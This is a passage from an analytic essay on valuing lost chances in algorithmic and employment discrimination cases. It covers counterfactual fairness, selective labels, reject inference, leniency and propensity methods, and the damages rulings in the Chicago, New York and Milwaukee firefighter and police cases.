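In many discrimination disputes, an expert has only records of past decisions and several plausible accounts of what caused what. For such cases, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates a range for the effect of group membership. Software first finds the causal diagrams that fit the data, and the researchers discard any that contradict known facts, such as one in which a criminal record affects a person's age. The software then draws thousands of possible sets of equations and hidden variables that reproduce the data, computes the effect in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the answers. This is feasible when every recorded variable has a few categories, because a limited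 number of hidden types can then represent any possible hidden cause (at most 17 for four linked yes-or-no variables). On 50,000 simulated records, the ranges included the true values.

They then analysed COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Apart from any effect through the criminal record, being over 30 could have lowered the chance of a high score by up to 23.5 percentage points or raised it by up to 0.1. Through the charge and criminal record, being male could have lowered that chance by up to 5.8 points or raised it by up to 17.4, so even the direction of this effect is unknown.

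African-American defendants were 23 to 28 percentage points more likely to get a high score, a narrow range whose meaning was unclear. In Rho and colleagues' chosen causal diagram, race had no effect on the score, directly or through the criminal record. The gap came entirely from shared causes of race and the score, which might include where a person lives. COMPAS therefore satisfied the 2017 definition of fairness for race, even though Rho and colleagues think the gap should count as unfair. If a high score led to someone losing a place, the same data would support either no damages or damages of about a quarter of the place's value, depending on the definition. The finding also depends on rough categories, such as whether someone had more than two earlier charges.

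A court can still make an award when the range is wide, but the amount then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a tool cut someone's chance of getting a $36,000 post by between 0 and 23.5 percentage points. A claimant who has to prove the loss might get nothing, while an employer who has to disprove it, as American employers do once a court has found discrimination, could owe up to $8,460. An expert should also explain that the 95% range depends partly on the starting assumptions about the hidden variables. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest estimates to approximate the worst case.

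Two papers treat uncertainty about causes differently. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) deals with uncertainty about the causal diagram. Its measures include the positive switch rate, the share of rejections that become acceptances when the group changes. If the rate is 12% among 200 rejected women, about 24 of them would have passed had they been men, which could help a court set a total for a group claim. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) avoids causal models. It neutralises the features that stand in for a protected characteristic, re-runs the tool on the application and measures the change in score. This requires only the ability to submit applications to the tool. The method can't show whether the features it leaves alone, such as years of experience, already reflect earlier discrimination.

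### Can anyone change only a person's sex or race?

Some critics think the whole exercise rests on a mistake. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it treats race as something a researcher could apply to otherwise identical people, like a drug. In her view, race is more than skin colour or a name. She describes it as a social category that centuries of slavery, segregation and exclusion have created. Because race affects how people interpret everything else about a person, no one can be identical to Ana in every respect except race. She concludes that nobody can detect discrimination from counterfactuals alone, without a moral view of what is fair given what the categories mean.

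In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the argument to the equations of structural causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one equation and leave the others as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it, so it makes no sense to measure the effect of Catholicism with that belief removed. In the same way, they argue, the expectation that certain subjects or careers are for men is part of what sex means in society. On this view, it is a mistake to model career breaks as a separate effect of being a woman, as the equation that subtracts two years of experience for women does. Comparing Ana with a man who has her eight years of experience, or with a man who has ten, would not isolate the effect of her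 sex.

Kusner and colleagues had already replied to an earlier form of the objection. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible alone, and they call it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. Other defenders define the cause more narrowly, and Mossé and colleagues summarise three of their proposals. Greiner and Rubin study what decision-makers perceive, Sen and Wasow study the components of race one at a time, and Weinberger studies the signals of race that a person gives off. A name on a CV fits all three. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) warn that equating the effect of perceived race with discrimination matters a great deal, because such studies could then be used to establish or discredit claims in court.

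Mossé and colleagues think the objection depends on the mistaken assumption that race and its components must all sit at the same level of a model. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is red and also because it is crimson, and the two explanations are compatible. Race could likewise be a high-level description of lower-level facts such as names, appearance and education. Nobody can change race without changing some of those facts, but race can still cause worse treatment. The researcher has to state which facts make up race, and others can then dispute the list. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing the right comparison is still a moral judgment.

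This reply seems good enough for a court, which has to make that kind of judgment anyway. In 2020 the US Supreme Court said its test for sex discrimination was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The test doesn't cover every unlawful decision. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note, an employer also breaks federal law if sex was one motivating factor among several. The test also doesn't settle whether Ana's missing two years are part of the "one thing" to be changed.

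The objection is also much weaker against the 33% figure than against the 67% figure, which requires an expert to invent a career for Ana as a man. The expert gets 33% by deleting a ten-point deduction from the tool and leaving Ana as she is, much as an economist sets a group indicator to zero in a regression.

Another approach uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the person's group and all the equations fixed and identify what else would have had to be different for the result to change. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) take this approach in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*. In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but only the qualified people from the minority, so a majority applicant has two ways to get the job and a minority applicant has one. Two papers from late 2026, *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*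 and *Transporting the Past*, develop the technique further.

In Ana's case, a woman with eight years' experience needed 40 marks for her written answers, while a man with eight years needed only 30. An expert can establish this without imagining Ana as a man, and it is good evidence that the tool held women to a higher standard. It does not give the probability that Ana's answers earned at least 30 marks, which a court would still need to value her claim.

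## How would a rejected applicant have fared at the later stages?

Re-running or modelling the tool can show how likely Ana was to reach the interview. To value her lost chance of the job, a court also needs to know how often people like her succeed at interview, but the employer has results only for the people it interviewed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome they want to predict, such as a hire or a repaid loan, and an earlier decision determines whose label can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases them.

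*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes two ways to think about the missing outcome, either as something that exists but is hidden or as something undefined unless someone accepts the person. A rejected borrower's ability to repay is close to a hidden fact, but how Ana would have done in an interview that never took place is closer to undefined. This fits the courts' habit of valuing other people's decisions as chances.

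### When later outcomes matter

Claims for benefits awarded under fixed rules don't need this estimate. For jobs and tenancies, the next competitive stage matters because it determines whether the claimant would have got the place. Anything after that, such as how long Ana would have stayed in the job, affects only what the place was worth.

Loan cases are easy to get wrong because an applicant whose correct score was above the cut-off would have got the loan even if she was going to default. How likely she was to repay does matter if the tool was unlawful and an expert has to build a replacement from repayment data. It can also affect the value of the loan to her, since a borrower who defaults on a car loan may lose the car.

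With medical treatment, the later outcome is recovery, which is what the patient may lose. If software wrongly refuses a patient a treatment that raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 60%, the patient loses 20 percentage points of that chance. Doctors can observe the 60% only among patients chosen for treatment, who may have been healthier to begin with. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in predicting recovery from neurological illness. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain and expert estimates for the rest.

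### Why accepted people are a poor guide

The success rate of accepted applicants can overstate how well rejected ones would have done. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests this with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused, and 66% of those borrowers fell that far behind.

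Monedo usually accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If 39% of the people it accepted fell behind, then 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have done so, because the two groups together average 66%. The shortcut would put a rejected applicant's chance of repaying at 61%, when it was between 16% and 27%.

The error can also go the other way. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based only on their online applications, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed. Among interviewees, those whom recruiters had been most inclined to interview did no better than the others, and perhaps slightly worse. At a company like this, many rejected applicants may be at least as good as the interviewees.

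Even a careful match between accepted and rejected people can fail because an organisation may record the two groups differently. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the American lender LendingClub. The recorded amount for a rejected applicant is the sum they requested, but for an accepted borrower it may be what remained after the credit department reduced the loan. An expert who matches a $12,000 loan with a $12,000 request may therefore be comparing people who asked for very different sums.

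### Comparing people near the cut-off

If a tool has a pass mark of 70, an applicant who scored 69 is probably much like one who scored 71, and the employer interviewed the second. To estimate how the first would have done, an expert can take four steps:

1. Collect the scores and results from several past rounds.
2. Choose a narrow band of scores just above the pass mark.
3. Work out what share of the people in that band the employer hired.
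4. Check that the people just below the mark resemble those just above it in experience, education and anything else on record.

In *Biondo*, the 25 firefighters who ranked just above the plaintiffs could have served as this kind of comparison.

The fourth step is needed because recruiters may have moved their favourites above the cutoff, which would make the people just above it unusually strong. The comparison also fails if something else changes at the same score, such as an automatic second interview. A wide band includes people who are less alike, but a narrow one may contain too few people to give a reliable rate.

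This method suits people whom the tool rejected because of wrong data. If their correct scores would have been above the cut-off, the employer has already interviewed people with similar scores.

Ana is in this position if she was rejected because of the misread date. With the right date, the tool passed her in 80 of 100 re-runs. Suppose the employer's records show that it hired 30 of 200 interviewees with scores like hers, or 15%. Her chance of getting the post was then 0.8 × 0.15, or 12%, and her award is 12% of $36,000, or $4,320. That is $720 more than the first estimate, which used the average for all 50 interviewees. If a court treats passing the tool as a past fact, the award is 15% of $36,000, or $5,400.

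With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% runs from about 11% to 21%, so the award could reasonably be anywhere from $3,100 to $5,900. A single round might include only 20 people with similar scores, three of whom got the job. The interval would then run from 5% to 36%, and the award from about $1,500 to $10,400.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that someone who sometimes fails the screen could still have a better chance at interview than the average interviewee, because the recruiters' preferences at that company did not predict who would get the job. But if an employer's scores usually predict success at interview, an expert should check an estimate like Ana's carefully.

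Multiplying the two figures is valid if the interviewers never see the tool's score. If they do, a run that gave Ana a high score would also have helped her at the interview, so the expert should use the hiring rate that goes with each run's score. It also matters whether the 15% counts hires or offers. In Li and colleagues' data, 1.1% of applicants received an offer but only 0.6% took the job. For an applicant who would certainly have accepted, the relevant figure is the offer rate, which in that data is nearly twice the hiring rate.

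### Strict and lenient reviewers

The cut-off comparison is much less useful when the wrong was the lack of a human review. A reviewer might have advanced someone who scored well below the cut-off, and the employer interviewed nobody with a similar score. But if the employer has used human reviewers elsewhere, some of them will have been more generous than others.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used differences in judges' leniency to study bail in New York City. Its data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, the choice of judge depended mostly on who was working, so it was close to random. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. Many defendants jailed by strict judges were therefore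 very similar to defendants released by lenient ones, and the court recorded what the released defendants did.

The same reasoning works for recruiters. Suppose an employer gives two recruiters 1,000 applications each at random. The strict recruiter passes 80 people to interview, and the employer hires 12 of them (15%). The lenient one passes 120, and the employer hires 14 (about 12%). The lenient recruiter's 40 extra interviews led to two extra hires, so applicants who would have passed only with the lenient recruiter had about a 5% chance of being hired. Calculating their damages from either recruiter's overall rate would more than double the award.

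This calculation assumes that the employer assigns applications to recruiters more or less at random. It also assumes that a recruiter affects the result only by granting or refusing the interview, and not, for instance, by writing an enthusiastic note to the interviewers. Finally, it assumes that the lenient recruiter would pass everyone the strict one would, which may not be true if they look for different things.

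Li and colleagues checked these conditions at their company. Among 54 recruiters who had each handled more than 50 applications, one at the 75th percentile for leniency passed 50% more people than one at the 25th. Leniency was unrelated to the applicants' recorded characteristics, so assignment looked random. Strict and lenient recruiters also seemed to rank applicants similarly. Interviewees passed by strict recruiters were hired no more often than those passed by lenient ones, which suggests that strict recruiters were not better judges of applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the same idea into a general method and examines how much these comparisons can show.

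The comparison gives no direct evidence about people whom every reviewer would reject. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) addresses this by extending the trend across judges. Suppose 10% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 60% of people, and 14% do when judges release 80%. A straight line through those points gives 18% if judges released everyone. The paper uses this approach to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants, including those whom judges had jailed.

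The three economists later applied the same method to an algorithm in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They found that it recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, although its training data did not include race. That difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations.

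Extending the line to a 100% release rate is reasonable in New York because lenient judges already release more than 80% of defendants. If an employer's most generous recruiter interviews only 10% of applicants, the line has to be extended from 10% to 100%, and the answer depends almost entirely on its assumed shape. If a single program applies the same cut-off to everyone, there are no strict and lenient reviewers to compare.

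### How lenders guess the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's random loans to test several methods. They measured how often a scoring model ranked a borrower who fell behind as riskier than one who repaid, where 50% is no better than guessing. A model that ignored rejected applicants scored 79.8%. Labelling every rejected applicant as a bad borrower was the worst method, at 66.8%.

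Another common method trains a model on accepted borrowers, uses it to label the rejected ones, and trains a new model on both groups. It got 80.3%. Parcelling, which lets the lender assume that rejected people are riskier than accepted people with the same score, got 80.4%. The researchers' own method reached 81.7% by leaving out rejected applicants who were very different from accepted borrowers or almost the same as them. They concluded that reject inference can improve scoring only modestly.

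These small gains matter to a lender, but a court needs to know whether the guesses are right about the rejected applicants themselves. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a model on approved loans to small businesses in Malaysia, then used it to rate 264 rejected applicants. The model rated 256 of them high-risk and none low-risk, and the paper concluded that the rejections "were not arbitrary". The ratings don't prove this, because the training data included no rejected businesses and there were no repayment records for them to check the ratings against. A lender shouldn't be able to defeat a claim with this kind of evidence alone.

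*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) goes further in a study of 9,780 loan applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted, but the outcomes for the rest are missing. In 2013 researchers published a method of correcting for those missing outcomes. One of them has now reproduced the analysis and concluded that the bank's data cannot determine what the method was supposed to correct.

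The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference can make a model more accurate overall while it catches far fewer of the people who will default. This can happen when defaults are rare. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that predicts everyone will repay is right 96% of the time and never identifies a defaulter. In a damages claim, such a model would make almost every rejected applicant look like a safe borrower.

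### Letting a few people through at random

Monedo's 1,967 random approvals provided better evidence than these guesses because the lender's judgment had no part in choosing them. An employer could similarly interview a random 2% of the applicants its tool rejects, without telling the interviewers which applicants those are, and record the results. This would remove the need to assume that accepted and rejected applicants are alike.

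The main problem is that a precise estimate needs many people. Monedo's sample was large enough to estimate the 66% to within about 2 percentage points. If only 50 of those borrowers resembled a particular claimant, the margin would be about 13 points. Ana's employer rejects 450 people each round, so a 2% lottery would add nine interviews to the usual 50, and it would take about 22 rounds to collect 200 results. A large employer could collect them much faster, and a software supplier could combine results from several customers if their jobs and interviews were similar.

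Lenders also have to accept losses. Two thirds of Monedo's random borrowers fell behind, and the loan may have left some of them worse off.

### Weighting people by their chance of selection

When the lottery has unequal odds, or when human decisions are variable enough to act like a lottery, an expert can correct for the odds. The method is inverse-propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that the system would let a person through, given what it knew about them. Someone with a propensity of 0.1 represents ten similar people, nine of whom the system probably rejected, so their result counts ten times:

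Average success rate = (1/n) × the sum, over everyone let through, of Yᵢ/eᵢ

Here n is the number of applicants, Yᵢ is 1 if person i succeeded and 0 if not, and eᵢ is their propensity.

Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 experienced people and 100 career changers. It interviews 40 of the first group and finds 12 good enough to hire, and interviews 10 of the second and finds one. The success rate among interviewees is 13 out of 50, or 26%. The propensities, or chances of being interviewed, are 0.4 and 0.1, so the weighted total is 12/0.4 + 1/0.1 = 40. Dividing by 200 applicants gives a success rate of 20% for the whole pool.

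A claim on behalf of the 150 rejected applicants needs their average chance of success, so the weight changes from 1/e to (1 − e)/e. The 12 successful experienced applicants now count for 1.5 each, and the successful career changer counts for nine. The total is 27, which is 18% of 150. If the career changer had failed the interview, the estimate would have been 12%. A single interview can change the result even more if the employer's propensities are very small.

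Li and colleagues used this method to estimate how many of an algorithm's preferred applicants the company would have hired, including those whom recruiters had rejected. They estimated a rate of 32% for an algorithm that picked the applicants with the best predicted chances, and 27% for one that also favoured unusual applicants to gather information about them. The recruiters' actual rate was 10%. The figures for the algorithms are estimates from old records, and the company never used either algorithm to choose its interviewees.

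*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which methods of this kind can give a single figure. First, after the expert adjusts for the recorded information, selection must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, everyone must have had a real chance of being selected and a real chance of being rejected. If the first condition fails, the data may support only a range.

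Bail judges may violate the first condition because they see a defendant's manner and clothes, which are not in the records. The condition is more plausible at the company Li and colleagues studied, where recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was not in the data. It should be even more likely to hold when a program decides alone, provided the employer has kept everything the program used.

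Programs are more likely to break the second condition. New York's judges released nearly half of the defendants whom Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, so outcomes were recorded even in that group. LendingClub made no loans to the 180,903 applicants in the *Hidden Tails* data with scores below 660 or to another 23,097 with no usable score, who together make up six in ten of its rejections. Their propensity of acceptance was zero, so weighting can't estimate how they would have fared, because they had no accepted counterparts.

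Li and colleagues' second algorithm would interview more unusual applicants, and 24.3% of its choices were Black or Hispanic, compared with 9.4% of the recruiters' choices and 4.2% of the first algorithm's. But it has a similar drawback as a source of evidence for damages. At any given moment it either chooses a particular applicant or does not, so a small lottery would give better propensities. A tool based on a language model, like the one in Ana's example, accidentally provides a partial lottery for applicants near its cut-off, because its scores vary between runs. An expert can use those applicants' results if the employer recorded the probabilities or can still re-run the tool.

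## How are damages set when many people were excluded and few places existed?

The 12% estimate of Ana's chance, based on the re-runs and past interview results, assumes that the tool made a mistake only about her. If it misread dates on other applications too, several people have a good claim to a share of the same five posts, and their chances, calculated separately, may add up to more than five. American judges have faced this problem mostly in cases about firefighters and police officers, where one exam or one chief shut out far more people than there were jobs.

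### Chicago's lottery

In 1995 Chicago gave a written exam to 26,000 people who wanted to be firefighters, according to Courthouse News Service. The city rated anyone who scored 89 or more as well qualified and anyone who scored 64 or less as unqualified. It told the people in between that they had passed but would probably not get a job. From May 1996 to November 2001 it hired 11 groups of recruits, drawing names at random from the well-qualified group until none were left. About three quarters of that group were white and 11.5% were Black, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lewis v. City of Chicago*.

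About 6,000 Black applicants had scored between 65 and 88, and they sued as a group. The city admitted that the cut-off put Black applicants at a disadvantage but argued that it was a business necessity, and lost that argument in 2005. Both sides then agreed that without the cut-off the city would have hired 132.4 more Black firefighters. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, Gottschall (2007) ordered the city to offer 132 jobs to members of the group, chosen by lottery, with back pay for the whole group. An appeals court later excluded the first round of hiring from the case because the first complaint came too late to cover it, which left 111 jobs. Insurance Journal reported that under the final order of August 2011, the rest of the 6,000 would share $30 million, or about $5,000 each.

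That $5,000 fits a lost-chance calculation. With 111 jobs among 6,000 people, each person lost a 1.85% chance of getting one. Dividing $30 million by 111 values each job at about $270,000, and 1.85% of that is $5,000.

The ABA Journal's *Chicago Will Borrow $80M to Pay Settlement with Black Firefighters* says officials first expected to pay $30 million to $40 million. A press report reposted on the blog MultiCultClassics (2012) put the bill at $78.4 million. By then, 4,674 of the 5,850 people who did not get jobs had filed claims. Their lawyer expected cheques of nearly $11,000 if nobody else filed, or $9,000 to $10,000 if everyone did. The cheques would total between $50 million and $60 million, so other costs, perhaps pension contributions, must have made up the rest.

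Equal shares made sense in Chicago because the city had hired by lottery. If it had put everyone who scored 65 or more into the draw, a person with 66 would have had the same chance as a person with 88. Nobody had to compare the applicants, and an equal share was close to what each had lost. It was not exact, since some of the 6,000 would have failed the physical test or the background check.

Suppose instead that an employer hires in order of score, and that an unlawful cut-off costs a group of 600 people 12 jobs. In a lottery, each of the 600 would have lost a 2% chance, but here the 12 highest scorers have each lost a job and the other 588 have lost nothing. Equal shares would give nearly all the money to people who had lost nothing. Rank-order hiring would also have complicated the question of fault. Easterbrook (2011), who wrote the appeals court's decision in *Lewis*, said the court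 would then have had to examine each round of hiring separately. An employer might be able to justify preferring people who scored 100 to those who scored 85, but not those who scored 90 to those who scored 88.

Gottschall used averages wherever she could not identify individuals. The city wanted to draw the new recruits' seniority dates at random from its past hiring rounds. She gave them all the same average date instead, and praised that method because "it does not try to achieve precision when precision is impossible". The city also proposed estimating what the 6,000 had earned in other jobs from a sample of about 100. She thought sampling would cost a lot and add little, so she used government wage statistics. The two sides' experts disagreed about which pay grade fitted people who had passed the exam but never trained as firefighters, so she took the midpoint.

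She also rejected the city's argument that it should owe no interest because nobody could tell who would have got the jobs, pointing out that the city had caused that uncertainty. But she refused to add income from second jobs, although 28.1% of firefighters nationwide had one and their shifts leave them many free days. Nobody could show who would have taken a second job, what work they would have done or for how long.

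The order gave the group less relief for later chances at promotion. In 2023, 117 members asked for relief for promotions they had missed by starting so late. Gottschall refused in 2024, partly because circumstances had not changed enough to justify altering the order. The firefighters in *Biondo*, however, received a percentage for each later rank.

### New York's ranked list

A court used equal shares for New York firefighter candidates, even though the city hired in rank order. Candidates had to pass a written exam and a physical test, and the city then worked down a list based mainly on their combined scores. In 2009, federal judge Nicholas Garaufis found that neither the pass mark nor the ranking usefully separated good candidates from bad ones. The list therefore couldn't show who would have been hired under a lawful system, and the court had no other ranking to use.

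The same distinction matters for screening software. If the tool misread some dates, an expert can correct them, and the corrected ranking is still the employer's lawful one and can separate strong claims from weak ones. But if the scoring itself was unlawful, the ranking can't determine what each applicant lost.

*United States of America v. City of New York* (Garaufis, 2012) describes how the government's statistician, Bernard Siskin, first estimated the number of jobs Black and Hispanic applicants had lost. If Black candidates had passed the first of two exams at the same rate as white candidates, 519 more would have passed. Siskin assumed they would have got through the later stages at the same rate as those who did pass, which gave 114 extra hires. Similar calculations for Hispanic candidates and for the second exam brought the total to 293.

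That assumption is subject to the selective labels problem, because nobody saw how the 519 would have done at the later stages. The city objected that candidates lower on the list dropped out more often. Garaufis kept the figure, partly because he had relied on it in earlier rulings.

The total was $128,696,803 in lost wages before any deduction for other earnings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Sets $128 Million Aggregate Back Pay Damages in Employment Discrimination*. Nearly all of it was for the 293 lost jobs, and about $3 million was for 249 people the city had hired late. Siskin spread the 293 jobs across the training classes in proportion to their size, because someone who joined in 2001 would have earned much more by 2010 than someone who joined in 2007.

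In June 2012 Garaufis set out how to divide the money. The method is easiest to follow with the largest group, the Black candidates who took the first exam. They had lost 114 jobs worth $62.2 million. Suppose 500 of them turn out to be eligible:

1. Divide $62.2 million by 114. Each lost job was worth about $545,600.
2. Divide $62.2 million by 500. Each claimant's share is about $124,400.
3. Divide the share by the value of a job. The result, 22.8%, is the claimant's chance of having been hired, and it equals 114 divided by 500.
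4. Multiply the claimant's other earnings by 22.8%. If they earned $400,000 elsewhere over the period, that gives $91,200.
5. Subtract this from the share, which leaves about $33,200, and add interest.

For each year, the court did the subtraction and calculated the interest. The fourth step is needed for the same reason a court must subtract Ana's other earnings before it takes 10%.

The city and the government argued most about how many people to divide the lost jobs among. The city wanted to count everyone who might have been eligible, whether or not they had filed a claim. In a simpler case with 10 lost jobs, 100 eligible people and 50 claimants, dividing by 100 gives each claimant 10% of a job, and the employer pays for five jobs. Dividing by 50 gives each claimant 20%, and the employer pays for all ten.

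Garaufis divided the total loss by the number of claimants. He reasoned that the city owed the full loss either way, so any windfall to claimants came from victims who had not claimed, not from the city. He also thought many of the people who did not claim probably knew they were ineligible. To the extent that eligible people did not claim, his method charges the employer the right amount but overpays individuals, while the city's method pays individuals the right amount but undercharges the employer. I expect a court that cares about deterrence to choose his method.

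The parties in the New York case settled in 2014 for about $99 million, including benefits and interest, shared among 1,470 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Case*. The average was about $67,000, several times what the Chicago applicants received. Chicago had more than 50 excluded applicants for every lost job, compared with about five claimants per lost job in New York.

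### Counting every rival in Milwaukee

Sometimes only a few of the people who lost out go to court. Between 1996 and 2003 Milwaukee's police chief, Arthur Jones, filled 41 captains' posts. Seventeen white male lieutenants sued, and a jury found that he had intentionally favoured women and minority candidates. The trial judge then asked the jury to estimate each man's chance of promotion, "keeping in mind other qualified Plaintiffs". The judge seems to have assumed that any other lieutenant who wanted promotion would have joined the case.

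Ripple (2007), in *Alexander v. City of Milwaukee*, overturned the awards because the 17 men who sued had competed against every eligible lieutenant, including those who had not sued. If 50 equally qualified lieutenants are eligible for one post, each has a 2% chance, but counting only the 17 who sued would raise that figure to about 6%. Ripple put the burden on the plaintiffs to show how they compared with all their rivals.

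He also held that awards for emotional distress must shrink with the chance of promotion. That is harder to accept, because an officer with a 5% chance has lost little pay, but the insult of being passed over because of his race may be as great as for an officer with a 50% chance. German law compensates for the insult separately, as the three-month cap shows.

The case went back for new calculations and then settled, without published awards. Pan and Gastwirth (2013), in *The appropriateness of survival analysis for determining lost pay in discrimination cases*, used data from the case to show how they would have estimated the losses. Gastwirth had suggested a method to the plaintiffs' expert, so he was not a neutral outsider.

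### A model of promotion over time

Survival analysis comes from medicine, where it estimates how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here it estimates how long lieutenants wait for promotion. Each lieutenant has a promotion rate at any moment, which depends on the vacancies at the time and on his own record:

rate = baseline × exp(−2.13W − 0.17D − 0.01B + 0.41S − 0.02S²)

W is 1 for a white man and 0 for anyone else, D is 1 for a detective, B is years of service before becoming a lieutenant, and S is years as a lieutenant. The numbers come from the department's records. Since exp(−2.13) is about 0.12, a white man was promoted at about 12% of the rate of a comparable colleague who was not a white man. The S terms mean that seniority helps at first and then helps less.

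To estimate what would have happened without discrimination, Pan and Gastwirth set W to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged, much as an expert might delete the ten-point deduction from Ana's tool. If R is the sum of a man's rates up to some date, his chance of being a captain by then is 1 − exp(−R). A white lieutenant with a 10% chance of promotion over some period would have had a 59% chance with W at zero.

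They then multiplied each year's chances by that year's pay gaps. Captains have three pay levels and move up one each year. Under the model, the first plaintiff had a 19% chance of being on the lowest level in 2001, 23% on the middle one and 31% on the highest. Captains on those levels earned $2,548, $5,200 and $7,956 more than he did, so his expected loss for the year was about $4,170. They added up the yearly losses, with pensions and an allowance for inflation, to get his total.

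The jury had instead picked one date and one percentage for each man, and the court's expert used those. The table compares the results for three of the 17 men.

| Plaintiff | Jury's estimate | Court's expert | Survival model | Model after adjustment for fixed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lieutenant from 1997, retired 2002 | 80% chance in March 1999 | $160,381 | $118,819 | $52,043 |
| 2: lieutenant from 1995, never promoted | 50% chance in March 2002 | $87,612 | $200,510 | $87,823 |
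| 3: lieutenant from 1995, promoted December 2003 | 80% chance in October 2000 | $24,570 | $42,128 | $18,452 |

The jury was generous to the first man, who had been a lieutenant for less than two years on the date it chose. In the model, his chance of promotion was 14% after two years. The jury was hard on the second man, whose chance had reached about 96% by the date it chose for him. Using a single date also ignores promotions a man might have won earlier, which is why the third man's loss is larger in the model than in the expert's figures.

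The model's approach is better than the jury's because it uses every promotion and lets a man's chances grow with his seniority. But figures like $118,819 overstate its precision. The estimates rest on only 40 promotions, Pan and Gastwirth give no margins of error for the awards, and they had to assume the baseline rate stayed constant after their data end in May 2003.

### The adjustment for fixed places

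The model also predicted far too many captaincies. With W at zero, it predicted 72.3 promotions for white men and 19.1 for everyone else, a total of 91.4, when the chief had made only 40. The simulated admissions committee had the same problem, since giving every woman a man's chance would have admitted too many people. The favoured officers had a high promotion rate only because others were held back, so that rate can't be extended to everyone.

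Pan and Gastwirth explain the correction with a simpler case. An employer has 80 majority and 20 minority candidates, all similarly qualified, and gives all 20 promotions to majority candidates, a rate of 25%. At that rate, the minority candidates would have won 5 promotions, bringing the total to 25 when only 20 were available. Multiplying the 5 by 20/25 gives 4, a fifth of the promotions, which matches the minority share of the candidates.

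For Milwaukee the factor is 40/91.4, or 0.438, which produces the last column of the table. The corrected total looks plausible because white men's predicted share is 79% (72.3 of 91.4), and they made up roughly 80% of the lieutenants. The three men's awards total $158,318, 42% less than the court's expert gave them. The second man's award is almost the same as the expert's figure, but only by coincidence.

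Scaling everyone's chances by the same factor is crude, though. The second man was almost certain to become a captain in the unadjusted model, but has less than an even chance after the adjustment. If seniority counted, the most senior men would probably have kept more of their chances and the junior men less. An expert could instead simulate the 40 promotions one at a time, giving each eligible lieutenant a chance equal to his rate divided by the sum of the rates of all eligible lieutenants. The chances for each vacancy would then add up to one, so no later correction would be needed.

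### Ana and 29 others

Suppose the tool misread dates on 30 applications in Ana's round, and each of the 30 had the same 12% chance as Ana. Those chances add up to 3.6 posts. Adding the 5 posts the employer filled gives 8.6, but only 5 existed. Scaling by 5/8.6 reduces Ana's chance from 12% to 7%, and her award from $4,320 to about $2,510. The employer's bill for all 30 falls from $129,600 to about $75,300, the value of 2.1 posts.

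Claimants should accept a cut even though 3.6 is already less than 5, because the 12% came from rounds in which Ana's rivals were ordinary interviewees. About 24 of the 30 would have passed a working tool, and people with their scores win posts more often than the average interviewee. Putting them all in the same round makes it harder for each of them to win.

The 7% figure is at the low end because it assumes that the employer would have interviewed the 24 in addition to the 50 people it did interview. If the employer would have kept to 50 interviews, the 24 would have displaced 24 of those people, whose chances should be subtracted from the total. If the displaced people were average candidates, with a 10% chance each, the total falls to 6.2 posts and Ana's chance rises to 9.7%, worth about $3,480. But they would have been the lowest scorers of the 50 and may have been weaker than average,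 which would move the figure back towards 7%. Without evidence about them, 7% is the cautious estimate.

Ana's damages also depend on who else sues. If only 10 of the 30 make claims and the court follows the New York method, those 10 share the value of all 2.1 posts, and Ana gets about $7,530. That makes sense in a group case that settles everyone's claims at once. If Ana sues alone, a court has no good reason to give her more than her own 7%, because the other 29 could still bring claims.

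### Can a court pay by formula?

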